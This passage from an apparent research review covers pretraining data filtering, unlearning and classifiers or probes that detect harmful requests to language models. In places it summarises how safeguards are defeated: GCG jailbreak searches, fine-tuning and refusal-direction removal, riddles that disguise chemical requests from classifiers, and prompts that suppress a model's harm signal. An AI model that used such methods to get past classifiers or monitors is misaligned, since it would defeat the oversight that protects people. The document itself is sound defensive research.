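One alternative that Shumailov and colleagues discuss is to teach a model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits, which requires the model to keep the concept. Another, suggested by Li, Pan and colleagues, is to give ordinary users the unlearned model and reserve the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. A developer who did this could also use the original to check requests and answers without ever having it answer the public.

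## Leaving harmful text out of pretraining

Unlearning starts with a model already trained on harmful text. A developer can instead remove that text before training. This allows a cleaner experiment, in which researchers train two models the same way, one on all the text and one on a filtered version. If there is a large difference in what the models recognize or refuse, it probably comes from the missing text.

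Much of this filtering has targeted toxic language, such as insults, threats and sexual content, and developers still filter for it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Experiments on toxic language suggest that filtering can weaken a model's ability to recognize harm. Filtering looks much better in later experiments on hazardous biology, but they didn't measure whether models could still recognize harm.

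### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections from two public text collections, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (web pages, books, scientific papers and code). To filter out toxic text, they scored every document with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. They then removed all documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest.

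They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it could identify such text. For the identification tests, they first fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from the same dataset. The table gives the results for C4. The last two columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model over four identification tests (three of which appear here) and three toxic generation tests.

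| Text removed from C4 | Text kept (%) | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 | Identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92.2 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
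| Score above 0.3 | 60.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

On C4, the strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered toxicity identification by about 5%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples, where the round 4 score fell by 8.6 points. The ToxiGen score fell by less than one point. The strictest filter removed about as much of the Pile as of C4, but lowered identification by only 2.7% for the model trained on the Pile. The model whose training data excluded the least toxic documents had the best identification scores on every test and also generated the most toxic text.

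The losses are fairly small, but the fine-tuning may have hidden part of the effect. Every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples of toxic text just before the test, so the scores reflect only the losses that remained after this training. A filtered model might do considerably worse without the fine-tuning.

The filtered models also trained on less text, which could have made them worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for their question-answering tests, where filtering also lowered scores, but it is a less likely explanation for the loss in identification. Removing the Pile's books, which make up 7% of its text and contain a lot of toxic language, lowered identification by 1.3%, while removing its biomedical papers, which make up 15%, lowered it by only 0.2%. Identification improved when Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of C4 for being badly written.

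It is harder to tell which part of the removed text mattered. A toxicity filter also removes text that describes harm without endorsing it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call such text topical and distinguish it from toxic text. A guide to hiding a camera from a flatmate would count as toxic, while a news report about a landlord caught filming his tenants would count as topical. They estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages in large web collections are toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% are topical. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, so even allowing for different definitions, most of what it removed was probably not toxic in this sense. The models may have become worse at identifying hate because they had read either fewer insults or fewer discussions of why insults are hateful.

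Filtering out only the toxic pages is difficult. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported an incident.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If reading toxic text helps a model recognize it, a developer might want to add some to the pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this by training versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for its abusive content. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

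The models became steadily better at classifying text as toxic or harmless as the share of 4chan posts in pretraining grew. They answered yes or no after being given four examples, with no fine-tuning, so this test avoids the main problem with the earlier one. Linear probes on the models' attention heads were also more accurate with 25% 4chan data than with none, by about one percentage point on average (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads separated toxic from harmless text especially well.

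Without steering, models trained on 4chan also wrote more toxic text. But they became less toxic than the clean model when Li and colleagues steered them away from toxicity by shifting the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the models' loss on ordinary text, which rises when steering damages their ability to predict language.

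| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

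The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan. With more than that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a similar pattern. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen, the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5, and the model with 20% scored 29.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave a benefit of less than two points.

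Li and colleagues explain this by how the model stores the concept. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature $i$, with a direction $v_i$ of length 1, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Suppose the toxicity direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the direction for some harmless feature, such as informal speech, is $(0, 1)$. Their entanglement is 0.8, so pushing the activations one unit against toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units against informal speech. If the harmless feature lay along $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, the entanglement would be zero and steering against toxicity would not affect it. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a direction that overlaps with other features,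 and that more toxic examples give toxicity a direction of its own.

In experiments on tiny transformers with only four dimensions for twelve features, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as examples of the rare features became more common. The experiments on language models measured probe accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about entanglement.

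The steering results don't fit the explanation perfectly. If training on 4chan had given the model a cleaner direction for toxicity, steering along it should do less damage to the model's other abilities. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the model trained on 4chan and by 0.28 in the one trained without it. Perhaps the same setting changes the first model's activations more. It is fairer to compare medium steering with 4chan to strong steering without it, since these raised the loss by about the same amount. In that comparison, the model trained on 4chan was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The results for weak steering and DPO are stronger evidence that exposure to 4chan helped.

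4chan also differs from C4 in ways other than toxicity. It is full of short, informal arguments between strangers, and C4 may contain fewer of these. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

Training on toxic text did not by itself make the models more resistant to attacks. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automatic search for jailbreak strings, on 200 harmful requests. It succeeded on 82% of them with the model trained on 10% 4chan data and on 80% with the clean model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. So the exposure seems to have made later interventions more effective. This would also fit the modest success of the toxicity unlearning described earlier, since those models had presumably been trained on a fair amount of toxic text.

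### Rewriting, refusing and labelling

A model can be exposed to harmful subject matter without being trained on raw abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subject matter but changed how the text presented it. They gave each document in a large web collection a harm score from 0 to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the collection.

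Another language model rewrote the moderately harmful documents to explain the harm. For example, a web page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The worst documents became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person declines and explains why. Maini and colleagues then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages so that the model being trained would learn to associate the tag with harm.

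All the models then had the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusals. After that, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this last step.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
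| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0 |
| With warning tags added | 8.4 |

The main result is the drop from 38.8% to 8.4%, but filtering alone raised the rate by five points. The three kinds of teaching text then lowered it by 23.8 points, and the tags lowered it by another 11.6. Maini and colleagues say that the moral lessons gave the largest gain, but by their figures the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the rewritten documents (10.2) or the refusals (8.5). The order in which these were added may matter, since each addition had less left to improve.

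The tags depend directly on the model recognizing harm. Once a model has learned when to expect the tag, it can predict the tag for its own writing. Maini and colleagues used this to filter output by generating several candidate continuations at once and discarding the half most likely to be followed by the tag. This only works if the model has seen harmful text with the tag attached, so a developer can't use it and also remove all harmful text. Timing also mattered, since about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded when they introduced the tags only during instruction training.

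Maini and colleagues explain the damage from filtering by arguing that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but the filtered model did see harmful requests, along with refusals, during its instruction training. The test also measured how well the refusals survived training on mathematics, and a model could still recognize a harmful request after that training but no longer refuse it. They didn't ask the models which requests were harmful, so the result could reflect weaker recognition or just refusals that later training weakened more easily.

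In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) later removed a refusal direction from the activations of each of these models and counted how many harmful requests each model still refused. The model trained with every ingredient lost the fewest refusals, and the one with rewritten documents and tags also held up well. The models trained only on filtered text, or on filtered and rewritten text, lost many more. The filtered model had therefore learned to refuse some harmful requests, but its refusals were easier to remove.

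Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of training spreads the signals behind refusal over more of the network, but they didn't measure this. Their method may also have missed the relevant direction in some models. As they describe it, they separated the activations for harmful and harmless requests and subtracted each group's average before looking for the direction. This cancels the difference between averages that Arditi and colleagues had used. If a model kept refusing after the edit, its refusal might have been spread widely, or the edit might have removed something other than the relevant direction.

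### Filtering out knowledge about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out technical biology and got a much better result than those above, which all make filtering look like a mistake or at best a trade-off. They tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would stay ignorant of it even if someone with access to its weights tried to teach it.

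*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A filter first searched each document for terms typical of biothreat research, using a list of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's summary of the paper. The strong version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The weak version was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it removed only the documents that a small classifier also flagged, about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

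O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. They found that a third of these questions were poor tests of knowledge, because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 25% expected from guessing:

| Training text | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
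| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models still beat chance on the remaining questions. In a harder version of the test, which hides the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones did no better than guessing. Filtering barely changed general ability. On MMLU, for example, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%. To check that the filtered model wasn't just unfamiliar with the test format, O'Brien and colleagues trained it and the unfiltered model on other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

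O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps, while defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred. The attack still took little computing, about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good enough text to train on.

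They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with invented facts and mixed the rewritten versions into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and on some tests it made the models better at answering the questions. Even false texts may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

### Putting the facts back in the prompt

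A model that hasn't memorized a fact may still be able to use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. This partly confirms Shumailov and colleagues' argument that a user can restore missing knowledge through the prompt.

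The test is easy, because the abstract contains the answer and the questions were supposed to be trivial for anyone who could read it. It shows that the filtered models could still understand a passage about dangerous biology, but not that they could plan an experiment from it or judge whether someone asking about it meant harm.

Models defended with Circuit Breakers, the method that changes the activations harmful inputs produce, did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, whether or not their training text had been filtered. So filtering had removed the facts but left the model able to understand text about them, while Circuit Breakers disrupted that ability. This makes filtering look more promising for a model that has to examine dangerous material, but a weaker safeguard against a user who can look things up. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in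 the prompt.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier ones by hypothesizing that filtering can deny a model precise knowledge, while exposure to harmful text can help it resist harmful propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request. Precise knowledge is what a model can get only from a small part of its training text. For example, a model can't easily work out from cooking blogs and legal documents which mutations help a virus spread. But a model needs no special facts to insult someone, so it can still write insults after they are filtered out of its training text, and it may have a poorer grasp of what to avoid.

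Ordinary facts are enough to answer the hidden-camera request, so a sensible prediction of the hypothesis is that filtering out guides to covert filming would do little to stop a model from helping. Training the model to recognize and decline such requests should work better.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. They tried to make both models comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning them and by using prompts that began with several examples of compliance. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to the prompts. The hypothesis predicts this result for a propensity such as compliance.

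But the two experiments used models that differed in size and training, and they filtered out different kinds of text. One tested models on biology questions, while the other measured compliance. The difference in filtered text may explain the contrasting results without any appeal to propensities. The biology filter removed a narrow technical literature, while Maini and colleagues' filter removed everything with the slightest sign of harm, presumably including many discussions of why something is wrong. Their rewritten documents improved safety without containing the original abuse, which suggests that models may need text about harm more than harmful text itself.

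An experiment could separate these explanations by removing only text that promotes abuse and keeping text that discusses it. If the resulting model were less abusive and just as easy to train to refuse, exposure to the harmful behaviour would be unnecessary, and the first half of the hypothesis would be wrong. Raw 4chan posts helped in Li and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that removing such text might not have this result.

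Some evidence limits the claim about propensities. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic generation, so filtering can change what a model tends to write before any safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI affects how well aligned a model is later, and that the effect lasts through safety training and further harmless fine-tuning. If leaving out stories about misbehaving AI systems were enough to produce this effect, that would count against the hypothesis. If the effect came from adding stories about well-behaved ones, it would support Maini and colleagues' view that teaching works better than hiding.

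Other experiments support the claim about knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

It is less certain how long the effect of filtering lasts under further training. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. The largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood about three thousand times as much text. Also training the model to predict medical text badly raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens in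 *DETER*.

The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning many of the facts in them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model knew specific facts. Medicine is also a much larger subject than biothreat research, and more of it probably remains in other documents after filtering. But if filtered models also regained precise, dangerous facts this quickly, filtering would offer little protection for a model whose weights are public.

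Recognizing harm can require precise knowledge. To detect a coded insult, a model has to know the code, which may appear only on the forums where people use it. A filter could remove that knowledge as effectively as it removes knowledge of virology. This might explain why Longpre and colleagues' filtered models did worst on DynaHate's deliberately difficult examples. If so, a filter that successfully removes knowledge could also weaken the model's ability to recognize misuse of that knowledge.

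*Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle whether a model trained on filtered data can recognize a dangerous biology request or learn to refuse one, because its main models had no instruction training and answered only test questions. The models are public, so other researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same safety training and compare their judgements of such requests.

Another way to get a matching pair of models, one with the dangerous capability and one without it, is to keep the harmful text but confine what the model learns from it to parameters that a developer can later switch off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) use this method. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a single training run of this kind can produce both models.

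## Classifiers and probes that detect harmful requests

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model can still put a separate detector in front of it. The detector's task is easier than the model's because it doesn't have to answer the request. To flag the request about hiding a camera from a flatmate, the detector has to connect the request with secret filming and apply a rule against it, but it doesn't need practical details such as how long a small battery lasts.

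This works as long as the request's purpose is clear. Flagging a question whose purpose is hidden, like the earlier one about powering a small lens inside a flowerpot, requires some of the knowledge needed to answer it. So a detector may need very little know-how to catch most harmful requests, but much more to catch the ones a careful attacker would write.

### Training a guard model

A guard model is usually a small language model that developers have trained further to write a verdict instead of a reply. Qwen3Guard, an open family of guard models from Alibaba, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team built them.

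They began with a written policy that lists categories of harm, such as violence, non-violent crime and the sharing of personal data. The guard's prompt contains this policy and the conversation it has to judge. They then collected over 1.19 million labelled requests and answers, some from people and some from language models. To get varied requests about explosives, for example, they told a model to use words such as "bomb" and "TNT". They also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Where texts had no labels, larger Qwen models assigned them by vote.

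The guard labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". To find controversial texts, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient version of the guard and looked for texts on which they disagreed. A developer can then count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). This choice has a large effect on scores because test sets use different thresholds for harm. F1 scores combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that get flagged, and 100 is perfect. On a set of requests called Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On a set from OpenAI, it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. A guard therefore partly learns somebody's policy on what counts as harmful, and a low score can mean that this policy differs from the one used to label the test set.

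Many detectors output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a request counts as harmful. Harmful requests are rare, so the threshold has to be high. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of its flags are correct.

### Where the harmful examples come from

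Harmful requests take little know-how to write, but harmful answers are harder to get because safety-trained models rarely write them. To get such answers, the Qwen team used a 72-billion-parameter base model with no training in refusing. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). *CHILLGuard* (2026), a guard for Chinese text, used a model with minimal safety training.

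These models had to write harmful text without refusing, and the larger ones presumably had a fair amount of knowledge about the harms too. But the Qwen team and Sharma and colleagues describe checking for wrong labels and accidental refusals, not whether a recipe would work. A guard might learn just as well from a recipe with the wrong temperature. The harmful requests and answers for *Libra* (2025), another Chinese guard, came from ordinary instruction-tuned models, some with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. So a model's readiness to produce harmful text seems to matter more than its expert knowledge, at least for the broad categories that most guards cover.

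Detailed know-how may matter more for a guard model that must distinguish weapons work from ordinary chemistry. A developer who had filtered that know-how out of every model's training data would need another source of realistic examples, such as human experts or one unfiltered model kept in-house.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic builds its classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, purifying restricted chemicals is a forbidden category and explaining high-school chemistry is a permitted one. The helpful-only model writes requests and answers for these categories. Other programs then translate them, paraphrase them and put them into known jailbreaks, and the classifier trains on the results.

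An early version of the classifier withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. A later version, built to block requests about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

Those versions used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so the second judged the answer without having read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who exploited this by getting a model to call reagents "food flavorings". In one illustrative example, a request about making hydrochloric acid becomes a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", and the answer sounds harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the riddle. The researchers therefore switched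 to a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier one, which is about half the rate. Two is a small number to base a rate on, but it makes sense that reading both sides would help. The riddle mentions a vapour that turns blue litmus red, and a classifier needs to know some chemistry to use that clue.

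The latest published system adds a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed, whereas a guard model processes the text from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

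The probe has to give a score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tau$ is 1. If the scores at three points in an exchange are −2, 0 and 3, their weights are below 1%, about 5% and about 95%. When the exchange is harmful, training concentrates on the point that looks harmful and barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. The score of 3 is a false alarm if the exchange is harmless, and it receives nearly the whole penalty.

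In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

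Cunningham and colleagues also compared the probe with the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe caught almost as many as the classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also agreed with the classifier's less than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The main model's activations therefore seem to carry information about harm that the separate classifier doesn't use. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it may be responding partly to the topic.

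### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, relies entirely on the main model's harm signal at the end of the instruction. It needs some labelled requests, but no harmful answers and no second language model.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on prompts that had got past the main model's refusals, including some that try to persuade the model to help. With Qwen2 as the main model, Latent Guard classified 75% of the persuasion prompts correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. Latent Guard was also especially good at recognizing harmless requests that the main model had wrongly refused, so its higher score on the persuasion prompts did not come from flagging everything.

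Latent Guard's advantage over Llama Guard is less clear for other jailbreaks, such as added strings of characters and prompt templates. Zhao and colleagues describe it as comparable to Llama Guard, and better in some cases. Latent Guard should do badly on any prompt that suppresses the harm signal. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed that signal in Llama, so Latent Guard would probably miss many of them.

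Latent Guard should keep working after someone fine-tunes the main model to accept harmful requests, because such training leaves the harm signal largely unchanged. This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. It doesn't help when the model's weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the guard. An attacker who knew about the guard could also train against the signal directly, much as Atil and colleagues did with toxicity.

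### SIREN

Latent Guard reads one point in the prompt. SIREN, a detector from Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combines information from all layers of a general-purpose model. It works in four steps:

1. Average each layer's activations over all tokens of the text.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. Keep only the "safety neurons", the entries with the largest weights.
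3. Give each layer a weight that depends on how well its probe did, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best.
4. Join the weighted safety neurons from all layers and train a small neural network to classify the text from them.

The weight for layer $l$, whose probe has an F1 score of $f_l$, is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

If the worst layer scores 70 and the best 79, a layer that scores 76 gets a weight of 0.67.

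SIREN leaves the main model unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, it trains 14 million parameters, while a guard model fine-tunes all 4 billion. In one setting on Llama 3.2 1B, it selected only 571 of 32,706 entries, and its average score was less than two points below that of the best setting.

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on seven public datasets of harmful and harmless texts. They compared it with guard models that other developers had built from the same underlying models. These are the average F1 scores on the datasets' test portions:

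| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The comparison favours SIREN because it had learned each dataset's way of labelling, while the guards applied their own policies. With Qwen3-4B, more than half of the difference comes from the OpenAI dataset, where Qwen3Guard's score depends heavily on how it counts controversial texts. Qwen3Guard did better on two of the seven datasets.

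Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on reasoning traces, a kind of text absent from its training, and it beat the larger guards by 11.2% on average. They conclude that it uses general features of harm. But according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the prompts used to generate those traces came from BeaverTails, one of the seven datasets SIREN was trained on, so its training had probably covered similar subjects.

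### Size and knowledge

If detection took a lot of know-how, large detectors should clearly beat small ones. For Qwen3Guard, the difference depends on the test:

| Texts to classify | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese requests | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Requests in 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the average score by two points for English requests and ten for requests in many languages. These averages use the better mode for each dataset, so they somewhat overstate performance at all three sizes.

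Other comparisons also find little benefit from larger models on ordinary tests. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a model with 300 million parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion on two datasets. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains guards to work across different formats, reports only marginal gains from increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and attributes success more to how the training examples are structured.

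In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Llama Guard 3 scored higher with 1 billion parameters (59.9%) than with 8 billion (48.4%). Jiao and colleagues tested the same two guards, and the larger one scored higher, 77.0 to 70.7. These comparisons may therefore depend more on the test sets than on model size.

Size helps more consistently when requests are disguised. In the best-controlled comparison of the group, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks and lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous meaning and adversarial paraphrases. Model size also seems to matter more for explaining a harm than for detecting it. In *EMBGuard* (2026),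 which covers physical hazards for robots, guards with under 5 billion parameters matched much larger models at spotting a risk, but the quality of their descriptions depended more on size.

The model that answers a request can also check it for harm afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They report that the assessments improve as the models become more capable. Greater knowledge and better reasoning could both contribute.

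The clearest subject-specific failures involve Chinese politics. Google's 27-billion-parameter guard, ShieldGemma, scored 15.3 on the Qwen team's own set of politically sensitive requests, while the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 84.3 in strict mode. ShieldGemma may lack the information needed to identify false claims about Chinese politics, or its policy may not cover them. Testing both guards with the same written policy would help separate these explanations.

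Model size is only a rough proxy for knowledge. A small model knows less about virology than a large one, but it is also worse at following a long argument or reading Thai. None of these studies built the same guard on two models that differed only in whether their training data included a dangerous subject.

### Harm or its surface signs

A small detector that scores well may represent harm in some general way, or it may respond to features that usually come with harmful requests, such as the word "bomb" or a typical turn of phrase.

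In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that some probes rely on a request's wording rather than its harmfulness. They trained probes on last-layer activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but naive Bayes, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95% on the same kind of test.

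They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep the sentence the same, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In a further version, GPT-4o also reworded these harmless requests. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Requests | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
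| Original | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Harmful content replaced | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| Replaced and reworded | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged most of the harmless requests about things like bread when the sentences resembled those in AdvBench, but few otherwise, so they had learned the form of the requests. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's questions, which sound alarming but are harmless, so they were reacting to vocabulary too.

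The probes also missed harmful requests. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B was trained with questions from BeaverTails as the harmful examples and ordinary instructions as the harmless ones. It recognized only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, which would have been enough to do well in training.

This doesn't show that the models themselves lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked them whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The test is fairly easy, and a model that reacted only to alarming words would probably pass it. But the models hadn't trained on those datasets' labels, so they couldn't have picked up the same accidental differences between them.

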